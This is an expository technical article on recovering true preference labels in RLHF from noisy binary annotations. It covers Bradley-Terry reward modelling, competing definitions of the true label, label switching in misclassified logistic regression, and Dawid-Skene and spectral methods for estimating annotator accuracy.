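# Identifying true preference labels from noisy binary feedback without gold labels

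## Preference labels, reward models and what counts as the true label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. Usually, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well.

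Some preference labels are wrong because annotators misread, hurry, guess, or lack the knowledge a question requires, and there are usually no gold labels to check them against. Statisticians have long worked on the same problem in other yes-or-no data, such as diagnoses from an imperfect medical test. Their models can often estimate how accurate the labels are without gold labels, but they assume that the labels are better than chance. Whether that assumption makes sense for preference labels depends on what counts as the true label, which the literature defines in more than one way.

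### From a comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. A reward model receives only the text and one binary label from this episode.

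To turn such labels into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves for ranking sports teams. It gives each response a hidden reward r and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The better response's chance rises to 73% with a reward gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3.

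Fitting the reward model means choosing rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Write y⁺ for the response that the annotator preferred, y⁻ for the other one and x for the prompt. The standard cross-entropy loss over N comparisons is

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the model currently puts A ahead by 1, a label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31. With a hundred labels on this one pair, 73 of them for A, the loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. Real datasets seldom have that many labels on one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical collection has one comparison for every two responses, far too few to estimate a separate score for each. The reward model instead computes r from the text, so what it learns on one pair carries over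 to similar pairs. In the simplest version, r is a weighted sum of text features, and the weights are fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

Once the reward model is ready, the developers train the language model, or policy, to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this stage, KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley-Terry probability, so questions about the labels apply to it as well. Errors in the reward matter more when optimizing the policy than when fitting the reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons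 and still mislead, because the policy moves towards responses the model overrates.

### Measures of label quality

In the definitions below, a label is 1 if the annotator marks A, the response shown first, and 0 if the annotator marks B.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | A label known to be correct, against which other labels can be checked | A calculator confirms that the sum in response A is right and the one in B is wrong |
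| Annotator accuracy, a | The probability that an annotator's label matches the true label | 80 matches in 100 pairs: a = 0.8 |
| Flip rate, ε | The probability that a label comes out reversed, when it is the same for every pair | A faulty button stores the opposite choice one time in ten: ε = 0.1 |
| Sensitivity | The probability of a correct label when the true label is 1 | A is truly better in 50 pairs and the annotator marks A in 45: 0.9 |
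| Specificity | The probability of a correct label when the true label is 0 | B is truly better in 50 pairs and the annotator marks B in 35: 0.7 |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 | 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Identifiable | Said of a quantity that unlimited data of the given kind would fix uniquely | Comparisons fix the gap between two rewards for a prompt, but not their level |

The annotator in the table leans towards whichever response comes first. If the developers shuffle the order, that leaning affects both responses equally, so the errors become symmetric, with accuracy 0.8 in either direction, and J stays at 0.6. In the symmetric case, J equals 2a − 1, or 1 − 2ε. A perfect annotator has J = 1, and one who guesses at random has J = 0. An annotator who always marks the worse response has J = −1, and those labels are as informative as perfect ones to anybody who knows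 the sign of J. The sign is hard to know because of label switching, a swap of hidden classes and error rates that leaves the data equally probable.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if infinite, exhaustive samples from it would be enough to recover its parameters. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so no amount of comparison data can determine the absolute level of reward. Some noise in the preferences helps, because an annotator who always picked the higher-reward response would show which response had the higher reward but not by how much. Knox and colleagues prove that the usual model can fail to identify the reward when its preferences contain no noise.

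Current usage of "gold" is looser than the table's. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, uses the word for human preference labels in general. LMArena (2025), a site where visitors vote between two chatbots, used it for the topic labels of prompts, counting a label as gold when at least two of four language models voted for it. Both are reasonable reference labels, but neither has been verified the way the answer to an arithmetic problem can be. For much of what RLHF covers, there is no obvious way to get a label that has been. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity or pace no program can verify.

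### Three senses of "true"

Every entry in the table that mentions a correct label presupposes some account of correctness. Three are in use.

On the latent-reward account, the true label names the response with the higher hidden reward. This account dates from the beginnings of the method. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes preferences as "generated by" a reward function, which the training then tries to recover. On this account, even an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly is often wrong. At a reward gap of 1, such an annotator picks the lower-reward response 27% of the time, and two of them choosing independently agree on only 61% of pairs. Disagreement between annotators therefore does not by itself show that anyone slipped, misunderstood or lied, and low agreement may just mean that the responses were close in reward.

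Sun and colleagues describe two possible sources of the 27%, both leading to the same formula. In the first, each annotator adds a personal bias to the shared reward of each response and then chooses deterministically, so the only randomness is in which annotator the developers happen to recruit. In the second, the annotator's scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random, like a game between two teams. Developers cannot tell these apart from a single label per pair, but they can by asking the same person again. If the variation is entirely between people, the second answer always agrees with the first, whereas if each comparison is independently random, the two answers agree 61% of the time at a reward gap of 1.

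There is a little evidence on whether annotators repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same response in 68% of them. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first rated one response much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. If every pair had the same reward gap and each answer were an independent draw, 68% agreement would correspond to picking the favoured response 80% of the time, a gap of about 1.4. The sample is tiny, and because the scale also allowed "about the same", some mismatches may be ties rather than reversals. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each annotator always answers the same comparison the same way.

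On the reflective account, the true label is the choice this particular annotator would make given time and attention to reflect. This treats a slip of the mouse as an error, but not a considered minority taste. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project on summaries, offers a hint of how much reflection might change annotators' choices. Its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Part of that rise may be deference to colleagues. The reflective account also assumes a stable preference behind each answer, and in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that there always is one.

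On the majority account, the true label is the choice that most members of some population would make. Developers rely on this account whenever they pool votes. In the summary project, replacing single labels with the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) combine the majority and latent-reward accounts in *Crowd-PrefRL*. They assume that there is an unknown ground-truth reward and that most users answer according to it, with noise. Users who consistently want something else then appear as a minority with a different reward.

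If everyone shares one reward and the noise is independent, the majority of a large enough crowd picks the higher-reward response, since σ exceeds one half whenever the reward gap is positive. When people's rewards differ, the accounts of the true label can give different answers. Suppose three people mildly prefer A, by a gap of 0.5 each, and two strongly prefer B, by a gap of 3 each. The majority prefers A, but the average reward favours B by 0.9. If each of the five gives one Bradley-Terry label, on average only 39% of the labels will be for A, so a majority vote over the labels would usually pick B even though most of the five prefer A. A single reward model fitted to a large number of such labels would put B ahead by 0.44.

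An annotator's measured quality also depends on the definition of the true label. Suppose all the reward gaps are 1 and the variation is entirely between people. An annotator who answers every question carefully then has a J of 1 measured against their own reflective choice, but such annotators have an average J of 0.46 measured against the shared latent reward. Claims that preference labels are "70% accurate" therefore mean little without a definition of the true label.

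The Bradley-Terry model does not determine what counts as the true label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the model is not a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. The reward represents whatever the annotators were responding to in the pairs they saw.

### What preference datasets contain

Separating these possibilities takes repeated labels on the same pair, the identity of each label's annotator, or both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, describes the usual record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, which provides neither. Chhan and colleagues found that public datasets typically don't combine annotator identifiers with multiple labels per item. They suggest cost as one reason; labelling a pair again costs as much as labelling a new one.

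Methods of collecting preferences have since become more varied. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a large multilingual dataset in which annotators choose among four responses, and compared it with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The older datasets are still used. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) analyses HH-RLHF and votes from LMArena's Chatbot Arena alongside Community Alignment. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, which has four annotations on every pair.

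| Dataset | Size | Labels per item | Annotator identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | One annotator per prompt | No |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | One annotator per prompt | Yes; median 19 comparisons each |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | At least ten annotators on 2,582 prompts | Yes; median 67 comparisons each |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs | Four | Yes; 227 annotators |
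| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Up to three, after filtering | None in the published examples |
| Arena 140k | About 140,000 votes | One | A session number, no user number among the key fields |

*Cultivating Pluralism* presents Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts. That claim seems too strong, given MultiPref, but few datasets combine overlap, identities and many judgements per person.

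Even when several people label a pair, much of the information can be lost before training. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still lay more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. They report a weighted kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.89 but attribute part of it to the filtering, so it doesn't estimate how often the original annotators agreed. For comparison, *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators diverged on 24% of the examples in the earlier HelpSteer2. The release described in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* keeps the remaining individual scores, with a short reason for each. However, a loader in the company's training library, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, reduces each pair to one chosen and one rejected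 response, discarding the individual scores and the strength of the preference. Researchers sometimes discard labels on purpose, as when *ResponseRank* (2025) sampled one of MultiPref's four annotations per pair to imitate typical RLHF data.

Public votes come with the least information for checking them. Each row in the Arena release holds a single vote. LMArena assumes that votes within one session generally come from one person, but about 70% of votes are the first in their session, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that ordinary users have no incentive to label correctly and may answer at random, while a company can monitor the annotators it hires. Across all these sources, the same person rarely rates the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

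The analyst sees texts and binary labels, and occasionally an annotator's name or a second label on the same pair. The reward gaps, the flip rate, each annotator's J and how much annotators' preferences agree are all hidden, and different combinations of them can produce the same label frequencies. For example, labels favor A 68% of the time if the reward gap is 1 and the flip rate is 10%, or if the gap is 0.78 and no labels are flipped.

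## Why misclassified binary data fit two opposite explanations

Medical statisticians face the same problem with diagnostic tests. If 40% of people test positive, the disease may be common and the test accurate, or the disease may be rarer and many of the positive results false. Statisticians usually also have covariates, which are other facts about each person, such as age or smoking habits. If the disease becomes more common with age, the way positive results rise with age gives information about the test as well as the disease. With suitable covariates, only two explanations of the data remain, and they are exact opposites.

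### The model and its mirror image

Let Y be a person's true status (1 if sick, 0 if healthy), S the test result and x a covariate. Ordinary logistic regression assumes that P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(β₀ + βx), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The intercept β₀ determines how common the disease is at x = 0, and β determines how fast it becomes more or less common as x grows.

A positive result can come from a sick person whom the test detects or from a healthy person whom it wrongly flags. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the probability of a positive result is

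P(S = 1 | x) = Se · P(Y = 1 | x) + (1 − Sp) · P(Y = 0 | x)

Since the two probabilities on the right add up to 1, this simplifies to

P(S = 1 | x) = (1 − Sp) + J · σ(β₀ + βx)

where J is Youden's J, Se + Sp − 1. Duan, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes*, study this version of the model, in which the error rates are the same for everyone.

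Now change every parameter at once. Replace Se with 1 − Sp, replace Sp with 1 − Se, and reverse the signs of β₀ and β. J turns into −J, and the first term, 1 − Sp, turns into Se. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the new probability of a positive result is

Se − J · (1 − σ(β₀ + βx)) = (Se − J) + J · σ(β₀ + βx) = (1 − Sp) + J · σ(β₀ + βx)

This is the formula we started with, so the two sets of parameters give every possible dataset the same probability. Testing more people therefore cannot help us choose between them.

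For example, suppose x is the number of years a worker has breathed in dust, and the outcome is a lung disease. If β₀ = −2, β = 1, Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8, then J = 0.7. The mirror image has β₀ = 2, β = −1, Se = 0.2, Sp = 0.1 and J = −0.7.

| Years of exposure | Share sick if the test is accurate | Share sick if the test is reversed | Share testing positive in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 28.3% |
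| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 71.2% |

In the accurate-test explanation, dust makes people ill and the test is positive for 90% of the sick. In the reversed-test explanation, dust protects people, and the test is positive for only 20% of the sick but 90% of the healthy. Both explanations predict the same test results at every level of exposure, but an employer would draw opposite conclusions from them.

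If exposure varied widely enough, the share of positive tests would level off near 20% at one end of the range and near 90% at the other. With enough data we could estimate both levels, but we could not tell from test results alone, however many we had, whether the people at the 90% end are sick and correctly detected or healthy and wrongly flagged.

Hochstedler and Wells (2023), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, explain that this problem, called label switching, occurs generally in models with hidden classes because the class names are arbitrary, so two classes can be named in two ways. The people who are sick under the accurate-test explanation are healthy under the reversed-test explanation. Their model also lets error rates depend on covariates, for instance if a test works less well in women. Label switching still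 occurs, reversing the signs of the disease coefficients and swapping the coefficients for errors among the sick with those for errors among the healthy.

Duan and colleagues print the mirror image without swapping 1 − Se and 1 − Sp. That version reproduces the data only when Se equals Sp. In the dust example, it would predict 18% positive results among unexposed workers instead of 28%. The slip does not affect their theorems, which exclude the mirror image by assuming Se + Sp > 1.

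### When more than two explanations fit

Label switching leaves two isolated solutions. A different ambiguity, which can occur at the same time, leaves infinitely many. Without covariates, the model reduces to a single equation with three unknowns, where p is the disease's prevalence:

P(S = 1) = (1 − Sp) + J · p

If 40% of people test positive, the prevalence could be 40% with a perfect test, 20% with Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.7, or 60% with Se = 0.6 and Sp = 0.9. These are three points in a continuous range of combinations that give the same result. J is positive in all three, so the better-than-chance assumption doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The same kind of ambiguity arises in the example where labels favor response A 68% of the time, which could result from a gap of 1 with some flips or a smaller gap with none.

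Covariates can remove this ambiguity. Each distinct value of x adds an equation, while the number of unknowns rises only to four (Se, Sp, β₀ and β). Three values of x should therefore be too few, but four might be enough. In the dust example, if nobody in the data had more than two years of exposure, Se = 0.646, Sp = 0.75, β₀ = −2.38 and β = 1.76 would fit just as well as the original parameters, despite a much lower sensitivity and a much larger effect of dust. Both sets predict positive test rates of 28.3%, 38.8% and 55.0%. For workers with three years of exposure, the new parameters predict that 63% will test positive and the original parameters predict 71%, so data on those workers would rule out one of the two sets.

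Counting equations doesn't prove that four values always suffice, because nonlinear equations can have several solutions. Duan and colleagues supply the proof. Any three values of x leave a continuous family of solutions, and they show that, as one moves along this family, the predicted share of positives at the remaining value of x moves in only one direction. Only one member of the family can match it. For models with several covariates, they prove that all the parameters are identifiable, given positive J, if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

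- One covariate takes at least four distinct values and has a nonzero coefficient.
- Two covariates have nonzero coefficients, and at least one of the two takes three or more values.
- Three covariates have nonzero coefficients.

The theorem assumes that every covariate takes at least two values and that every combination of values can occur. Three yes-or-no risk factors then give eight combinations, which is enough for the six unknowns, but two give only four combinations, too few for the five unknowns.

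All three conditions require the covariates to be associated with the true outcome. If dust had no effect on the disease, β would be zero and the share of positives would be the same at every level of exposure. Every value of x would then give the same equation, leaving one equation for three unknowns. A very weak association is nearly as bad in practice, because the equations are almost identical, so small random errors in the data cause large errors in the estimates.

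Duan and colleagues show that the usual likelihood-ratio test of whether any covariate matters stays valid in large samples, even though the error rates are not identifiable when none does. Analysts can therefore detect an association from misclassified data without knowing the error rates. The test does not determine the association's direction, because the mirror-image explanation has coefficients of the same size with opposite signs.

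The theorem also depends heavily on the logistic curve. If the risk of disease could follow any curve, a perfect test would fit the dust data too, with 28.3%, 38.8%, 55.0% and 71.2% of workers truly sick. The evidence against a perfect test is that no logistic curve passes through those four numbers. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability "relies critically on the parametric assumptions", and say that error rates which vary with the covariates need separate study. That caveat applies to the model of Hochstedler and Wells, where error rates do vary. Their argument from the naming of classes shows that there are at least two solutions, but it does not rule out more.

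### Choosing one of the two solutions

Hochstedler and Wells fit their model with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts from provisional parameter values and alternates between two steps until the fit stops improving. The first step computes each person's probability of being sick, given the test result and the covariates. The second re-estimates the parameters by logistic regressions that use these probabilities in place of the unknown true statuses.

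In the dust example, a worker with two years of exposure and a positive result has an 82% probability of being sick under the accurate-test explanation and 18% under the reversed-test explanation. Each explanation's probabilities lead the algorithm back to that explanation, so the starting values determine which one it settles on. Its output doesn't show that the other exists.

Label switching shows up differently in Bayesian fitting. Analysts usually run several chains, each of which draws a long series of plausible parameter values, and then pool the results. Different chains can settle around different solutions. If one chain centers on β = 1 and another on β = −1, the pooled average is near 0, as if dust had no effect.

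Since the two solutions are so simply related, an analyst who has found one can write down the other without fitting the model again. In the March 2024 version of the paper, the correction goes as follows:

1. Fit the model and take whichever solution comes out.
2. Compute the estimated sensitivity and specificity for each person, average them over everyone in the data, and calculate J from the averages.
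3. Construct the mirror image by reversing the signs of the disease coefficients and exchanging the two sets of error coefficients. Its J is the same number with the opposite sign.
4. Keep the solution with the larger J.

One of the two values of J is positive and the other is negative, so keeping the larger is the same as assuming that J is above zero. In a Bayesian analysis, each chain has to be corrected separately before the chains are pooled. Kimberly Hochstedler, who now publishes as Hochstedler Webb, maintains the R package COMBO, which carries out the whole procedure. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) applies the same correction when the misclassified variable is an intermediate step between a cause and its effect.

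Hochstedler and Wells tested the method on simulated datasets with known true statuses, 500 for each of three settings. The table gives the bias in the covariate's coefficient, which is the average difference between the estimate and the true value. It compares their EM estimates with those from a logistic regression that ignores misclassification and from SAMBA, an earlier package that assumes perfect specificity.

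| People per dataset | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bias if ignoring errors | Bias if assuming perfect specificity | Bias with the EM method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84.7% | 87.7% | 1.02 | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| 10,000 | 92.4% | 94.5% | 0.64 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| 5,000 | 84.6% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Ignoring even fairly small error rates causes large bias. With 10,000 people and more than 92% of labels correct in each class, the plain regression is still off by 0.64. The EM method removes nearly all the bias in every setting, and it loses little in the third, where SAMBA's assumption holds. It also recovers the error rates reasonably well. In the smallest datasets, it estimates a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 85.3%, both within three percentage points of the truth. The Bayesian version does worse there, estimating specificity at 94.0%.

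The EM estimate has low bias on average, but any single estimate can be imprecise. In the datasets of 1,000 people, its root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is about 0.40. This is still much lower than the plain regression's 1.02.

These simulations do not test the better-than-chance assumption, because J is positive in all three settings (0.72, 0.87 and 0.85). They show that the method works if J is positive, but they cannot show that J is positive in any real dataset. If the simulated tests had been reversed, the same procedure would have returned coefficients of about the right size with the wrong sign, and the model would have fit the data just as well.

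With real medical data, the mirror image is often absurd. Hochstedler and Wells analysed 12,731 people's responses to a 2020 US survey, in which 640 people (5%) reported having had a heart attack. They estimated that 76% of the men and 59% of the women who had had a heart attack reported it. Correcting for this misreporting raised the coefficient for smoking from 0.64 in the plain regression to 1.54. The mirror image of this result implies that smoking protects against heart attacks, and that about 99% of non-smokers of average age who exercise regularly have had one. People can reject this without a formal assumption, but only because of what they already know about heart attacks, since the survey answers don't rule it out.

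The correction assumes only that J is positive on average across the people in the data, and J can be much lower for some groups. The paper's first version analyzes 1,990 pretrial records from a Virginia county, treating a risk tool's recommendation and a judge's decision as two imperfect measures of whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who would reoffend, the tool recommended detention for an estimated 86% of those who were Black and 49% of those who were white. Average sensitivity was 67.5% and specificity 99.6%, so J was well above zero. Having two labels for each defendant did not rule out the mirror-image explanation, because swapping the hidden classes changes both labels' error rates together. The records also did not show who went on to reoffend, so calling the hidden class "recidivism" was an interpretation that the model's fit could not confirm.

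### Fifty percent accuracy and positive J

Hochstedler and Wells have stated their assumption as three different conditions, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. The abstract of the March 2023 version requires the outcomes to be correct at least 50% of the time. The algorithm in that version is stricter and requires average sensitivity and average specificity to each exceed 50%. The March 2024 version requires only that Se + Sp exceed 1, meaning that J is positive.

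Overall accuracy depends on how common the disease is:

accuracy = p · Se + (1 − p) · Sp

In the mirror image, the prevalence is 1 − p and the accuracy is one minus the original accuracy. Requiring "at least 50% correct" therefore selects one of the two solutions, as requiring "J above zero" does, but the two conditions may select different ones.

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | J |
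|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease, reversed test | 90% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 55% | −0.3 |
| Rare disease, oversensitive test | 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 45% | 0.3 |

In both of these mirror-image cases, 63% of people test positive. Suppose the disease is actually common and the test is reversed. Then 55% of the results are correct, which satisfies the 2023 abstract's condition that at least 50% be correct. But an analyst who keeps the solution with the larger J will choose the rare disease and get the direction of every coefficient wrong, so meeting that condition is not enough to justify the correction.

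If the data really came from the oversensitive test for a rare disease, choosing the solution with the larger J gives the right answer, while choosing the one with more than 50% accuracy gives the wrong one. This case seems the more realistic of the two, since doctors sometimes accept many false alarms to miss few sick people.

Accuracy is a poor guide to direction because a label can be accurate without containing any information. If 90% of people are sick, a test that is always positive is right 90% of the time, but its J is zero. Positive J means that positive results are more common among the sick than among the healthy, whatever the prevalence. That is closer to what people usually mean when they call a test better than chance.

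The stricter condition, that both rates exceed 50%, guarantees positive J and accuracy above 50%, but sometimes neither solution meets it. The 2023 algorithm keeps the fitted solution if it meets the condition and switches to the mirror image otherwise. When neither solution meets the condition, the algorithm switches away from whichever one the fitting reached, so the final answer depends on the starting values.

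This could happen with heart attacks. Hochstedler and Wells cite an investigation in which up to 80% of the heart attacks that doctors identified from scars on the heart had previously been missed. If self-reports had a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.97, J would be 0.17, and keeping the solution with the larger J would be correct. But an analyst following the 2023 algorithm would discard the correct solution if the fit had reached it.

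The software documentation still mixes the two rules. In the manual for COMBO 1.2.0, *Correcting Misclassified Binary Outcomes in Association Studies*, Hochstedler Webb (2024) writes that the package assumes sensitivity and specificity add up to at least 1. But the entry for the function that corrects Bayesian chains gives the older condition, that each rate is above 0.50.

Accuracy above 50% and positive J are equivalent when the two classes are equally common, because accuracy is then the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (1 + J)/2, which is above one half exactly when J is above zero. They are also equivalent at any prevalence if sensitivity and specificity are equal. Developers can meet the first condition in preference data by randomly shuffling which response comes first. The better response is then A in about half the pairs, so average accuracy above 50% and positive average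 J amount to the same assumption.

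## Estimating annotator accuracy from repeated labels

If several annotators label the same items, analysts can estimate each annotator's accuracy without covariates or gold labels, because accurate annotators agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones. Dawid and Skene designed the standard method for errors in patient records and published it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979).

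Their model gives each item a hidden true label and each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator gives each answer for each true label. With two possible answers, the matrix reduces to a sensitivity and a specificity. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one annotator's error doesn't help predict another's. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, call that assumption debatable but also call the model a workhorse of crowdsourcing.

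Dawid and Skene fit the model with the EM algorithm, as follows:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each annotator's error rates and the share of items in each class.
3. Use those error rates and shares to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

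Suppose three annotators label many pairs with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and each is equally accurate whichever response is better. They agree with the majority vote on 82%, 80% and 74% of pairs. These figures overstate their accuracy because each annotator's own vote helps determine the majority. With enough data, later rounds of the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", bring the estimates to 80%, 70% and 60%.

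The final estimates can overturn a majority vote. If annotator 1 marks A and the other two mark B, the labels have probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 if A is better and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 if B is. The algorithm therefore selects A, with 53% confidence. For these three annotators, a majority vote is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than annotator 1 alone (80%).

### Two annotators are too few and three are enough

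In the simplest case, A and B are each truly better in half the pairs, and errors are symmetric and conditionally independent. Let G be the true label and X_i be annotator i's label, with both coded as +1 for A and −1 for B. The product X_i·G is +1 when the annotator is right and −1 when wrong, so its average is a_i − (1 − a_i) = 2a_i − 1, which is J_i.

We cannot observe G, but it cancels when we multiply two annotators' labels, because G² = 1:

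X_i · X_j = (X_i · G) · (X_j · G)

Since the errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

c_ij = J_i · J_j

Here c_ij is the average of X_i·X_j, which equals the rate at which the two annotators agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Calculating it requires only the labels.

Two annotators yield one such equation with two unknowns. If c₁₂ is 0.24, J₁ and J₂ could be 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.8 and 0.3, or 1 and 0.24. The individual label frequencies do not help, because with balanced classes every annotator marks A half the time, however accurate they are. A third annotator adds one unknown and two equations:

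| Annotators | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 56% | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 54% | 0.08 |

Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ gives J₁²·J₂·J₃, and dividing by c₂₃ removes the other two annotators:

J₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36

So J₁ is 0.6 or −0.6. The three J's have the same sign because all three products are positive. The accuracies are therefore either 80%, 70% and 60%, or 20%, 30% and 40%.

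The two square roots are the two label-switching solutions, since reversing the sign of every J leaves every product J_i·J_j the same. Adding more annotators doesn't change this, but it does settle the signs of the J's relative to each other. For example, if only annotator 3 were reversed, c₁₃ and c₂₃ would be negative.

The full Dawid-Skene model, with separate sensitivities and specificities and an unknown class balance, also needs three annotators. Three binary labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, enough to match the model's seven unknowns. Ibrahim and colleagues show that not every annotator has to label every item, as long as enough of them label items in common, but their solution is also unique only up to a renaming of the classes.

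The formula for J₁² is unreliable when annotators are weak, because it divides by c₂₃, which is then small. An average of n values of ±1 has a standard error of about 1/√n when the true average is near zero. With 100 shared pairs, the standard error is about 0.1, which is larger than c₂₃ in the example. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that no estimator can avoid this problem. Halving every J requires roughly sixteen times as many items for the same margin of error.

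### How the methods choose a sign

Bonald and Combes choose between the two solutions by assuming that the sum of all the J's is positive. They then obtain each sign from the identity

J_k · (J₁ + … + J_n) = J_k² + the sum of c_ik over all other annotators i

For annotator 1 in the example, the right-hand side is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.72, so J₁ has the same sign as the sum, which is assumed to be positive. If all three annotators were reversed, the right-hand side would still be 0.72 and the rule would classify them as reliable.

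In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use the same three-way formula to combine rough automatic labels, such as those from keyword searches, and likewise assume that the labels are better than random on average. This assumption is weaker than requiring every annotator to be better than chance, and it differs from requiring most of them to be. If the J's are 0.9, −0.2 and −0.2, their sum is positive although two of the three annotators are worse than chance. An analyst who assumes that most annotators are better than chance would choose the mirror-image solution and reverse the one good annotator's labels.

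Starting EM from a majority vote assumes that the vote is right more often than wrong. If it is, the algorithm normally settles on the solution with the labels the right way round. If most labels were reversed, it would settle on the mirror image. Bayesian analysts can put the assumption in the prior instead. The manual for the statistical language Stan suggests a prior which, for two classes, gives each annotator an expected accuracy of 83% for each class and a 3% chance of being below 50%.

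The sign can be hard to estimate even when the positive-sum assumption is true. Bonald and Combes consider a crowd with two good annotators, two who are wrong as often as the good ones are right, and several others who are barely better than chance. Swapping the two pairs changes only the four annotators' weak correlations with the others. Telling the two cases apart takes more data as the sum of the J's approaches zero.

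### The spectral method

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a way to use all the pairwise agreements at once. They start from the covariance between each two annotators' labels, which under conditional independence equals

J_i · J_j · (1 − b²)

where b is the difference between the shares of the two true classes. This holds even if sensitivity and specificity differ. The last factor is 1 for balanced classes, and a 64–36 split reduces it only to 0.92.

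Each off-diagonal entry in the table of covariances is therefore the product of two annotators' J's, multiplied by a constant that is the same for every pair. The diagonal entries are the variances of each annotator's labels and don't follow this pattern, so Parisi and colleagues replace them with values estimated from the other entries. They then calculate the table's leading eigenvector, which is proportional to the list of J's. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so the overall sign of the J's remains unknown. They suggest choosing the sign by assuming that most annotators are better than random.

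The eigenvector's entries can be used both to rank the annotators and to weight their votes. The weighted vote approximates the most probable answer when the annotators' accuracies are close to chance. In the three-annotator example, the weights are in the ratio 6:4:2, so the vote is tied when annotators 2 and 3 both disagree with annotator 1. The full calculation gave annotator 1 a 53% chance of being right in that case.

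Parisi and colleagues found that, in simulations and on real data, the weighted vote was typically more accurate than a majority vote and a better starting point for EM. Chhan and colleagues later applied the weighted vote to preference labels from simulated crowds.

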